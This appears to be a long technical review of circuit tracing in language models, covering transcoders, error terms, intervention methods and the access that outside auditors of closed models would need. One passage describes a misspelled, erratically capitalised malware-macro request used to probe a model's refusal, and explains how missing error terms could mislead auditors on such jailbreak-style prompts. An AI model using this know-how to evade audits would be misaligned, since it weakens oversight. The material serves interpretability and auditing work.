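|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU thresholds | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
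| One budget per training batch, thresholds afterwards | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

With the best of these CLTs, features and embeddings supply on average 90% of the input to an influential node, but 38% of the influence on the output still originates in error terms. Applying the relation between the scores to these averages gives a walk of about four steps, each with roughly a one-in-ten chance of ending at an error term.

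The scores also depend on how many features are active. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, and *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes this to JumpReLU's larger number of active features. In the extreme case, if a researcher uses all of the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder, the replacement score is 1.0, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out, but most units in the graph are hard to interpret. A high score is informative only when few units are active and people can understand them.

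Larger dictionaries are unlikely to eliminate the error terms soon. *Cross-Layer TopK* found that doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued beyond the sizes tested, halving it would take about 76 times as many features. The errors are also largest in the middle layers, where many of the more abstract features are. With the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained variance was above 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36, and Cross-Layer TopK reduced it there by less than two percentage points.

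Pruning lowers the scores further, because pruned nodes count as errors. In Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example, pruning from 236 nodes to 27 lowered the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58.

### What a graph loses without error terms

If a closed model's owner returned the active features and the edges between them, but no MLP outputs or error terms, the edges would still be exact. Each edge depends only on its source, its target and the frozen paths between them. But the researcher could not tell how much of each node's input those edges account for.

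Error nodes can hide where a behavior came from. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for an Office macro that searches for passwords, with the key words misspelled and erratically capitalized. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. They suspect that the transcoder predicted the MLPs' outputs poorly because the prompt was so unlike its training data.

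Visible error nodes at least show that the explanation is missing, whereas a graph without them could look complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refusal feature gets 90% of its input from error terms, 6% from a feature for "macro" and 4% from a feature for "write". If the error terms disappear and the software rescales the rest, "macro" appears to supply 60% of the input and "write" 40%, and an auditor might conclude that the model refuses requests for macros. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text of this kind, so the graphs would be most misleading on prompts that auditors care about. The averages from *Cross-Layer TopK* don't cover this situation, because all 100 prompts were ordinary text on which the model predicted the next token correctly.

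A researcher who has the MLP inputs can calculate the error terms' total contribution to each feature, but not their individual contributions. The encoder computes the feature's true preactivation from those inputs, and this equals the sum of all edges into the feature. Subtracting the known edges, which come from features and embeddings, leaves the error terms' total. In the worked example, the known edges sum to 1.5 and the true preactivation is 1.59, so the error terms contribute 0.09.

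The total would have been enough to raise the alarm about the malware request, but not to show that the errors were on the scrambled words, because it isn't broken down by layer or position. The total can also hide large errors that cancel. If one error term contributes 0.8 and another −0.7, their sum is only 0.1. The replacement and completeness scores use absolute values, so calculating them from totals would make the graph seem more complete than it is.

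Error terms are unnecessary when the researcher wants to explain the replacement model itself. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains sparse features to capture what separates a reasoning model from the base model it was built on. It draws graphs without error nodes for responses that the base model produced with these features added. It acknowledges that graphs of the reasoning model's own responses would need error nodes. The owner of a closed model could publish a replacement model for outsiders to study, but they would learn how the replacement behaves, which would often choose a different next token from the one customers see.

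There is also evidence that models depend on the unexplained part of their activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an earlier study by Marks and colleagues, who built circuits from sparse autoencoders and included the reconstruction errors as nodes. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Because these errors came from sparse autoencoders, the effect may be larger or smaller with transcoders.

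### Error terms in vision-language work

The recent paper *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* computes each error from stored MLP outputs and includes it as a separate node, so it doesn't show that researchers can do without error terms. However, its formal description of the graph lists only token embeddings, features and output logits, and it doesn't report how much influence the error nodes have.

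That omission matters for one of its main examples. Gemma 3 4B was shown a hand with six fingers and answered that there were five. The researchers found no feature for "six" in the graph, and suggested that the image encoder may not have represented the sixth finger strongly enough or that the model ignored the evidence. The model may instead have represented "six" while the transcoder had no feature for it, in which case the information would be in the error nodes. The error nodes' share of the influence would help show whether this is plausible.

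Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, score how much each part of an image influenced a word by summing over features alone, without error terms. Their transcoders left only about 5% of the variance unexplained, and removing the highest-scoring parts of an image lowered the word's probability more than removing parts chosen with SAEs did. A features-only score can therefore be good enough for ranking parts of an image, but it doesn't measure how much of the prediction the features explain.

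### Mistakes in the calculation

Because an error term is defined as a remainder, any mistake in computing the reconstruction ends up in it. The circuit-tracer library had a bug of this kind, which Hanna and colleagues fixed in a release of January 2026. It affected skip transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from the MLP's input to the reconstructed output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\, x$$

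The library had left out $W_{\mathrm{skip}}\, x$ when computing the error terms, so each error term was too large by that amount and its outgoing edges were wrong. According to the release note, this affected graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made with skip transcoders.

The same release fixed a second bug, which affected the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3. Their prompts begin with four fixed tokens that the transcoders were not trained on, so the errors at those tokens are meaningless. The library should set these errors to zero, but before the fix it did so only for the first token.

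Checking that the edges sum to the preactivation may not catch a forgotten skip connection. If the software traces influence through the connection and also includes its output in the error term, it counts that output twice and the sum is wrong. But if it treats the connection's output as a constant, the sum is still correct, and the only symptom is that the transcoder looks worse than it is. An outsider who receives the MLP outputs can recompute the error terms and find the mistake. If the owner returns only error terms or edges, the outsider has to trust the owner's code.

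### Runs that don't repeat exactly

The true output and the reconstruction have to come from the same run, because the same prompt can produce slightly different activations each time. Commercial servers process many customers' requests in batches. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The order can change the total because computers round after each addition. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

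In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size shifted the residual stream by a median of about 1% of its length. The shift was about eight times smaller in float16, another 16-bit format that rounds more finely, and almost disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic.

If MLP outputs also shift by about 1%, an error vector a third as long as the output would be off by about 3%, which is tolerable. Recovering an MLP output by subtracting residual stream vectors from two different runs would be much less accurate. If the output is a twentieth as long as the residual stream vector, a 1% shift in that vector is 20% of the output.

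A tiny shift in a feature's preactivation can visibly change the graph if it crosses the feature's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the preactivation is 1.005 in one run and 0.995 in the next. The feature is a node in the first run's graph, but in the second run it is inactive and its whole contribution moves into the error terms. A researcher who combined the features from one run with the MLP outputs from another would get error terms that match neither run.

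Khatri found that changing the batch size in bfloat16 led to different tokens in 25% of cases by the twentieth generated token, even though the models always chose the most likely token. To trace a word in the middle of a reply, the researcher therefore has to send back the exact tokens that came before it instead of asking the model to write the reply again.

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, so a quantized model's computation differs slightly but systematically from the full-precision version's. If the transcoder was trained on the full-precision version and the owner records a quantized run, some of this difference will end up in the error terms, where nobody can distinguish it from concepts that the dictionary lacks. If the owner records the full-precision version while customers use a quantized one, the graph explains a different computation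 from the one that produced the customers' outputs.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) handles the unmodelled remainder in a way that also suits circuit tracing. To study how quantization affects particular features, it restores their full-precision values and leaves the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't model unchanged. Restoring no features then reproduces the quantized activation exactly, so any difference must come from the restored features.

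For circuit tracing, the simplest solution is to record everything in one run, on the version of the model under study, and keep that run in memory for the backward passes. Lower precision alone doesn't prevent this, since *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* ran all its attribution in bfloat16. If researchers need to reproduce a graph later, the model's owner can use software whose results don't depend on the batch. Khatri notes that some serving systems have begun to adopt such software.

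### Why an exact match proves little

Even a useless transcoder gives a local replacement model that matches the original exactly. If no feature were ever active, every reconstruction would be zero and every error term would equal the full MLP output, so the activations and logits would still be correct. An exact match confirms that the software's arithmetic is correct, but it is not evidence that the features correspond to steps in the model's computation.

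Small error terms are better but not conclusive evidence. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT could reconstruct its training data perfectly and still have learned a different function, which would show up only on unfamiliar inputs.

The cross-layer design also creates a risk that a CLT will skip intermediate steps in the model's computation. Suppose a model computes "Texas" from "Dallas" at layer 5, then "Austin" from "Texas" at layer 10. A CLT could learn a "Dallas" feature at layer 1 that writes the right vectors directly to both layers. The error terms would be zero, but the graph would show "Dallas" leading straight to "Austin". *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrated that CLTs do learn such features. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this because one feature that writes to many layers incurs a smaller penalty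 than a chain of several. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

Error terms can't reveal such a shortcut, because they measure only whether the outputs agree on the recorded run. But if the researcher suppresses "Texas" in the original model, "Austin" should weaken, which a graph with a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not predict.

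## Changing activations to test a graph

To find out whether a graph has skipped a step, the researcher has to change something inside the original model and observe the effect. Until then, the graph is a hypothesis about that model. The local replacement model matches the original exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues also treat graphs as a source of hypotheses to check and refine with interventions.

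For an intervention, the interface must run the model again, overwriting MLP outputs at chosen layers and token positions and holding the attention patterns at their recorded values. The rest of the model computes normally, and the interface returns the later MLP inputs and the output probabilities. Applying the encoder to those inputs shows which features changed. Little data has to be transferred if the owner's machine keeps the original recordings. For Gemma 2 2B, a change at one position in six layers takes 28 kilobytes to send, and the MLP inputs for a 64-token prompt take about 8 megabytes to return.

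The researcher usually multiplies a feature's activation by some factor $M$. A factor of 0 switches the feature off, and −1 reverses its contribution. The new MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a_s\, d_s^{\ell}$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the recorded output, $a_s$ is the feature's original activation and $d_s^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for that layer.

### How an effect gets counted twice

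A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researcher has to change its contribution at several of them. If the researcher makes each change when an ordinary run reaches that layer, later MLPs also respond to the earlier changes.

Suppose layer 1's MLP writes 1 unit in some direction and layer 2's MLP copies whatever layer 1 wrote, so the residual stream ends up with 2 units. A CLT could represent this with a single feature that writes 1 unit at each layer. To switch the feature off, the researcher subtracts 1 unit at layer 1. Layer 2's MLP then has nothing to copy and writes 0. Subtracting another unit at layer 2 leaves the residual stream at −1 instead of 0, reversing the feature's effect rather than removing it. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the excess can become large over many layers.

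### Constrained patching

Their main method, constrained patching, avoids double counting by calculating all the changed MLP outputs in advance:

1. The researcher runs the prompt normally and records the MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. The researcher chooses which features to change, the factor $M$ and a range of layers.
3. The software applies the formula above at every layer in the range.
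4. The software runs the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these new values and the attention patterns fixed at their recorded ones.
5. After the last layer in the range, the original MLPs calculate their own outputs, and the researcher reads the later features and the final probabilities.

In the example, both MLP outputs become 0, and so does the total.

The range has to stop before the end of the model, because otherwise no MLP could respond. But a range that stops early leaves out the feature's later decoder vectors, so no single range captures the feature's whole effect. In the acronym prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, the "Analytics" features act mostly through "say DAG" and similar features from layer 13 onwards. Ameisen and colleagues would therefore expect the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the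 range extends further. The shrinkage comes from the method, because a longer range fixes the outputs of the features that would have passed the effect on.

### Iterative patching

Iterative patching lets features inside the range change in response to an intervention. After changing a feature at layer 1, the software applies the transcoder's encoder to the altered residual stream at layer 2. This gives the features there new values, and some may switch on or off. The software calculates layer 2's output from these values and continues to layer 3. At the end of the range, it inserts the resulting residual stream into the original model, which computes the remaining layers.

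Inside the range, the transcoder computes the knock-on effects, so they can't show whether the original model would respond the same way. Errors can also build up as the software repeatedly encodes and decodes. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching better for testing edges. The circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues supports both methods but uses iterative patching by default.

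### Which results could refute a graph

A direct edge will almost always pass this test, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. In the chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", suppressing "Dallas" therefore weakens "Texas" nearly automatically. The effect on "say Austin" could contradict the graph, because it depends on MLPs that the researcher has left free to change.

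The range of layers therefore has to end before the intermediate feature affects later layers. Suppose a researcher changes a layer-1 feature over layers 1 to 5. A feature at layer 3 may change as a result, but the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 stay at their precalculated values, which removes at least some of the effect the layer-3 feature would have had.

Predicting which changes will have no effect is also useful. The essay *poking and editing the circuits* explains that changing a node in a proposed circuit should change the behaviour, while changing a node outside it should not. Ameisen and colleagues tested similar predictions on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Their graph showed one path to "basketball" from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing either group of features had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a comparatively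 small effect on the other group, as expected if the paths are parallel.

Sometimes the model's new answer is informative. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36 in the 36 + 59 example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The path for the sum's approximate size still supplied the tens digit, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the final 9 of 59 gave 91, where the same reasoning would give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

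### From Austin to Sacramento in an open model

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Texas-to-California feature swap on Gemma 2 2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value, using constrained patching over layers 16 to 21.

Before the change, "Austin" was the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.441. Afterwards, "Sacramento" was the most likely at 0.303, and "Austin" fell to 0.087. The prompt doesn't mention California, so the result is good evidence that the model represents the state internally and that this representation can determine which capital it names.

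This result is weaker evidence for each step in the graph. The library numbers Gemma's 26 layers from 0 to 25, so only the last four MLPs, in layers 22 to 25, could change in response. Some of the rise in "Sacramento" may have come directly from the California features' decoder vectors, without passing through features for capital cities. The activations were also far from their normal values.

Ameisen and colleagues often needed strong interventions too. In the acronym example, a factor of −1 on the only feature in the "say _A" group barely affected the output, while −5 had a clear effect. They also tried several ranges and usually reported the one with the largest effect. With that much choice, a researcher can find a setting that confirms the graph. Fixing the range and strength before the run would make the test more convincing.

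### How well graphs predict interventions

The Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 between influence in the graph and measured effects comes from a broader check on 20 prompts. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in each graph, using constrained patching from the layer where the feature reads to two layers later. They compared the graph's influence, including indirect paths, with the change in each later feature's activation relative to its original value. Few pairs of features had a strong influence in the graph but no measured effect, or the reverse.

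The graphs are fairly good at identifying which features affect which, but some of the agreement comes from direct edges, where this kind of test almost guarantees it. The comparison also used absolute values, so it counted a success even when a feature strengthened another that the graph implied it would weaken. Testing a 64-token prompt this way on the 18-layer model takes about 5,600 runs, one for each active feature. Together they process around 360,000 tokens, a modest amount of computing for a model's owner.

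In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, with attention patterns frozen in both, and compared how activations shifted in later layers. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Both measures got significantly worse over later layers, and the shifts diverged more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect this is because the original model recalculates its normalization denominators, while the local replacement model keeps them fixed.

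Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstruct MLP outputs better. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also argues that reconstruction and replacement are separate goals, and that a good replacement should respond to changes as the original does.

*DifFRACT* ran a related pairwise test on its image generator and reported fidelity comparable to Ameisen and colleagues' result. Its 86 target features came from its own case studies, so they may have been easier than average.

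Predictions can fail because the graph contains only features that were active on the original run, and suppressing one feature can let others switch on. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured this with sparse autoencoders. When one feature was removed, the standard graph's predictions for later features had a median relative error of 0.842. An alternative graph that kept inactive features and recalculated which ones would be active had an error of 0.050. When the feature was weakened by a tenth, few others switched on or off and both graphs were accurate. An interface that returned only the active features would rule out this kind of correction.

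A test can also show no effect when the graph is right. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single CLT feature usually changed nothing, because other features do much the same thing. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. This is a reason to suppress whole groups of features, although a successful test then gives less evidence about any individual feature.

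### How a CLT can rewrite a circuit

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues demonstrated step-skipping on a toy model. They set its weights by hand, so its mechanism was known. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs, each either 1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ.

The first layer has four neurons, one for each way in which a pair can differ:

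$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, for example, then e is 1 and f is 0. The second layer has one neuron, which combines these results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The CLT reproduced both layers' outputs on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the correct outputs directly to both layers. The CLT had replaced a two-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits. Per-layer transcoders learned both steps, because their first-layer features can't write to the second layer.

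The sparsity penalty encourages this because it uses the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4, or 2. If four separate features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths add up to 4. The tanh in the penalty further reduces how much the extra decoder vectors add, and in a CLT that limits only the number of active features, they don't count toward the limit at all. Nothing in the training objective rewards the CLT for keeping an intermediate step.

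There are signs of the same tendency in real models. On GPT-2, Lange and colleagues' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. *Cross-Layer TopK* found a milder pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base, where its CLT averaged 10 active features per layer but the number could vary between layers. Layer 3 had 13.8, although its output was easy to reconstruct, and the last layer had only 0.9. But layer 16 had the most, 14.4, so the CLT had not moved most of the computation to the earliest layers.

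Per-layer transcoders can learn the wrong mechanism too. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a layer that replaces each input number with its absolute value. With varied data, the transcoder correctly learned separate features for each number. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this whole input and produced the whole answer, which is sparser than using three features.

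A small change to the input would expose the mistake. Lowering the first number from 1 to 0.5 changes only the first output of the real layer, but in the transcoder it also weakens the memorised feature, which contributes to all three outputs. To fix this, Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which trains the transcoder to respond to small changes as the real layer does. This removed the memorised feature in the toy problem, though Olah describes the work as very preliminary. Using it on a closed model would require more access for training, because the owner would have to supply derivatives of the MLPs as well as their inputs and outputs.

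### A replication on a known mechanism

Before circuit tracing existed, researchers had partly worked out how GPT-2 Small completes a range of years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on the same model to see whether the CLT would reveal this mechanism.

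Many influential features favoured larger numbers, but often without comparing them with the starting year. One strongly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would support 62 as the end of a war that began in 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. One feature favoured small numbers, and another promoted even end years when the starting year was odd.

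The joint review describes a similar mismatch in arithmetic. Other research suggests that models represent numbers in a helix-like shape and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show lookup tables for particular digit combinations. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up geometric structure because their training doesn't reward preserving it.

Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. It measured what each feature contributes to the output but did no interventions, so its analysis does not show whether GPT-2 relies on these special cases or the CLT introduced them.

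### Whether interventions catch these errors

Defenders of circuit tracing can reply that interventions are meant to catch mechanisms a graph misses. In the Boolean model, removing the second-layer neuron stops the model from producing the right answer, although the CLT has no active feature in that layer. Lange and colleagues also found an example in Gemma 2 2B, which continues the MIT software licence's "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". A per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, but the CLT's graph had no counterpart, which made the continuation look purely memorised. When they suppressed the verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead.

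That experiment worked because a second dictionary had shown what to suppress. With only the CLT, the usual test can confirm a false graph. The shortcut feature described earlier reads "Dallas" at layer 1 and writes "Texas" at layer 5 and "Austin" at layer 10. Suppressing it over layers 1 to 10 removes both outputs by construction. If suppression stops at layer 5, "Austin" still disappears, because the original MLP at layer 10 no longer receives "Texas". Both results seem to support a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin".

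To find the error, the researcher has to calculate what the CLT implies for each layer separately. In the CLT, "Austin" comes from what the feature itself writes at layer 10, so removing only its layer-5 output should leave "Austin" intact, but in the original model "Austin" disappears. Ameisen and colleagues would like to predict the effect of changing any feature at any layer, and they acknowledge that their tests are much coarser. An interface should therefore let researchers write to individual layers and along directions they choose. Skipped steps would be harder to find if researchers could only turn a CLT's features up or down.

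Even then, a disagreement between two dictionaries doesn't show which is right. In the licence example, the model may have memorised the text, and the per-layer transcoders may have added structure that plays little part in recalling it. Suppressing the verb features shows that they can affect the answer, but not how much the model normally depends on them.

### What reading alone leaves unproven

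A researcher who can read activations but not change them can still check which features are active, how accurately they reconstruct the MLP outputs and whether they recur on related prompts. The essay *how far can observation take us* calls an explanation observationally faithful if it gives the same output as the model for every input in some domain, and asks whether this is enough to identify the right explanation.

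The Boolean model shows that recording activations isn't always enough to test a graph. The CLT matched both layers on every possible input, so there were no more inputs to record. The second layer's neuron reads a residual stream that contains both the original inputs and the first layer's results. Because those results always follow from the inputs, a researcher can't tell from recordings which of the two the neuron uses. The researcher could find out by setting the first-layer result e to 0 while leaving the inputs a and b unchanged, a combination that never occurs in a normal run.

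The same ambiguity would arise if outsiders could read a closed model's activations but not change them. They might find a "Texas" feature active on every prompt where the model answers "Austin". They could report that the model represents Texas on those prompts, but not that it uses this representation to reach the answer.

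## Versions of the method that need less access

Circuit tracing needs some kinds of access with any dictionary and others only with a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues prefer CLTs, but they point out that per-layer transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, can replace the CLT without changing the rest of the method. The researcher still freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators, computes the linear effects between active units, prunes the graph and tests it by intervention.

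To use a CLT, the researcher also needs recordings of every layer for the same tokens, has to train a dictionary many times larger than the model, and usually has to change several MLP outputs together to test a single feature.

### Per-layer transcoders

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) require the same MLP inputs and outputs as a CLT, but the researcher can record activations and train a transcoder for one layer at a time. PLTs also have far fewer parameters. For Gemma 2 2B, a set of two million PLT features has about 9 billion parameters, compared with 67 billion for the same number of CLT features.

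Testing a graph is also simpler with a PLT, because each feature writes to only one MLP output. The researcher changes that output and lets the change affect all the later MLPs. This avoids the double counting and the choice of a layer range that complicate interventions on a CLT.

The drawback is that the graphs have longer paths and leave more of the output unexplained. Besides the difference in average path length on the capital-analogy prompt (3.7 steps against 2.3), Ameisen and colleagues give scores for PLTs and a CLT with 10 million features each on their 18-layer model. The scores are for graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone":

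| Dictionary | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |

In both graphs, the completeness scores imply that about a fifth of the input to an influential node comes from error terms. Based on the relation between the completeness and replacement scores, a walk back from the output takes about 2.9 steps in the PLT graph and just under 2 in the CLT graph. If the PLT walk had been as short as the CLT walk, the PLT graph's replacement score would have been about 0.57. Most of the difference in replacement score on this prompt therefore comes from the number of steps, and little from how well each dictionary accounts for a single step.

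The paths are longer partly because of how models preserve information. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so normalization shrinks what an early layer wrote unless later layers write it again. Each repetition adds a step to a PLT graph, and if the dictionary lacks a feature for one of these steps, the researcher can't trace the path further back.

But some of the extra steps may be real computation. In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this. When researchers first proposed cross-layer features in 2024, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, they warned that the causal account these features give would probably differ from the model's actual mechanism.

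Comparing dictionaries with equal numbers of features favours the CLT, because each of its features takes more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues found that with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that CLTs for GPT-2 generally had better replacement scores than PLTs even with the same number of parameters, but that PLTs were "not dramatically worse".

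A graph can have a high replacement score without following the model's steps, and graphs built with PLTs may follow them more closely than graphs built with CLTs. Lange and colleagues, who showed that CLTs can skip steps, also measured how much each layer's features contributed to the top prediction in Gemma 2 2B. All the layers contributed comparable amounts with PLTs, while nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with a CLT. Different groups had trained the PLTs and the CLT, which may explain part of the difference.

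Ameisen and colleagues found a smaller difference between PLTs and CLTs when they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. Both predicted the direction of the resulting changes in later layers about equally well. PLTs had a smaller error one layer after the change, but the error then grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

Several designs are meant to provide a CLT's short paths with fewer resources. Lindsey and colleagues tried skip transcoders, which reconstructed GPT-2's MLP outputs better than ordinary PLTs but didn't improve the replacement score. They also tried an incremental CLT, in which a feature's activation builds up from layer to layer and features share the weights that write to each layer. It performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, and adding a skip connection brought its performance close to that of a full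 CLT.

Lange and colleagues suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. They have not tested this and expect it to prevent only the longer shortcuts. All these designs train on MLP inputs and outputs from every layer, so they save the researcher money without changing what the model's owner has to provide.

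### Raw neurons

A researcher who uses the MLPs' own neurons as nodes doesn't need to train a dictionary, which avoids the largest transfer of data and most of the computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits this way in Llama 3.1 8B.

They used the neurons' activations inside the MLP, before the MLP projects them back to the size of the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had often treated each number in the MLP's output vector as a neuron, which required circuits about 100 times as large for the same behaviour.

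Because neurons are nonlinear, the backward pass needs an additional rule. Most current models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the input vector $x$:

$$a_i = s_i\, g_i\, u_i, \qquad g_i = w_i^{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_i^{\mathrm{up}} \cdot x$$

The factor $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on $g_i$. Arora and colleagues use RelP, an attribution method that freezes $s_i$, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their recorded values. This leaves a product of two linear readings.

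Suppose $s_i$ is 0.8, $g_i$ is 2 and $u_i$ is 3, so the activation is 4.8. Multiplying each reading by its derivative gives 4.8 for $g_i$ and 4.8 for $u_i$, which together are twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient, so the contributions again add up to 4.8.

These edges are less exact than those between transcoder features. If a single source supplied the neuron's whole input and doubled in strength, both readings would double and their product would quadruple, whereas a transcoder feature's preactivation would only double.

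The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 more. They kept the top-ranked neurons and set the others to their average values. With about 200 neurons kept, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. When they set those 200 to their average values and kept the rest, the preference almost vanished.

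Circuits of SAE features needed to be about as large as circuits of neurons. The neuron circuits were compact partly because of RelP. Integrated gradients, an older attribution method, found larger neuron circuits and needed ten backward passes, while RelP needs one. Experiments with integrated gradients on Gemma 2 2B and 9B also favoured neurons over MLP outputs.

The edges between neurons were less compact. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers computed edges with backward passes that stopped at the MLPs in between, as in ordinary circuit tracing. They needed about 100,000 edges to preserve more than 80% of the model's preference.

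Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. An automatic search found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed the same six groups that the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku had found, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top prediction for five of the six. With "Texas" suppressed, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most of the answers from the capital to the state.

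Some neurons don't fit their group's name well. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'". The explanation also leaves out the other 234 influential neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

To support this version, the owner would have to return activations from inside the MLPs, because a researcher can't compute them from the MLPs' inputs and outputs without the weights. These activations take up about 59 megabytes for a 64-token prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. The interface could be simpler in other ways. It wouldn't have to accept arbitrary vectors, because a researcher can request a backward pass by naming a neuron. There are also no error terms, because the neurons together produce the whole MLP output.

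Some bulk recording would still be needed to find out what each neuron responds to. Arora and colleagues could use existing automatic descriptions of Llama's neurons, but an outsider studying a closed model would have to produce new ones by running text through it, though the owner's machine could keep only the strongest examples for each neuron.

### Why neurons had done worse in 2025

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did substantially worse than both PLTs and CLTs on all their measures. In that comparison, they set every neuron below an activation threshold to zero. For the graphs, they chose a threshold at which the remaining neurons were about as interpretable as the features in their smallest dictionaries.

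Arora and colleagues object that this tests only neurons selected by activation, when the obvious comparison is to run the same gradient-based tracing with neurons in place of the CLT. How strongly a neuron activates may not reflect how much it matters to a particular answer. The two results are also compatible. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the neurons could stand in for the MLPs on varied text, while Arora and colleagues tested a choice between two verb forms and compared neurons with SAE features rather than transcoders.

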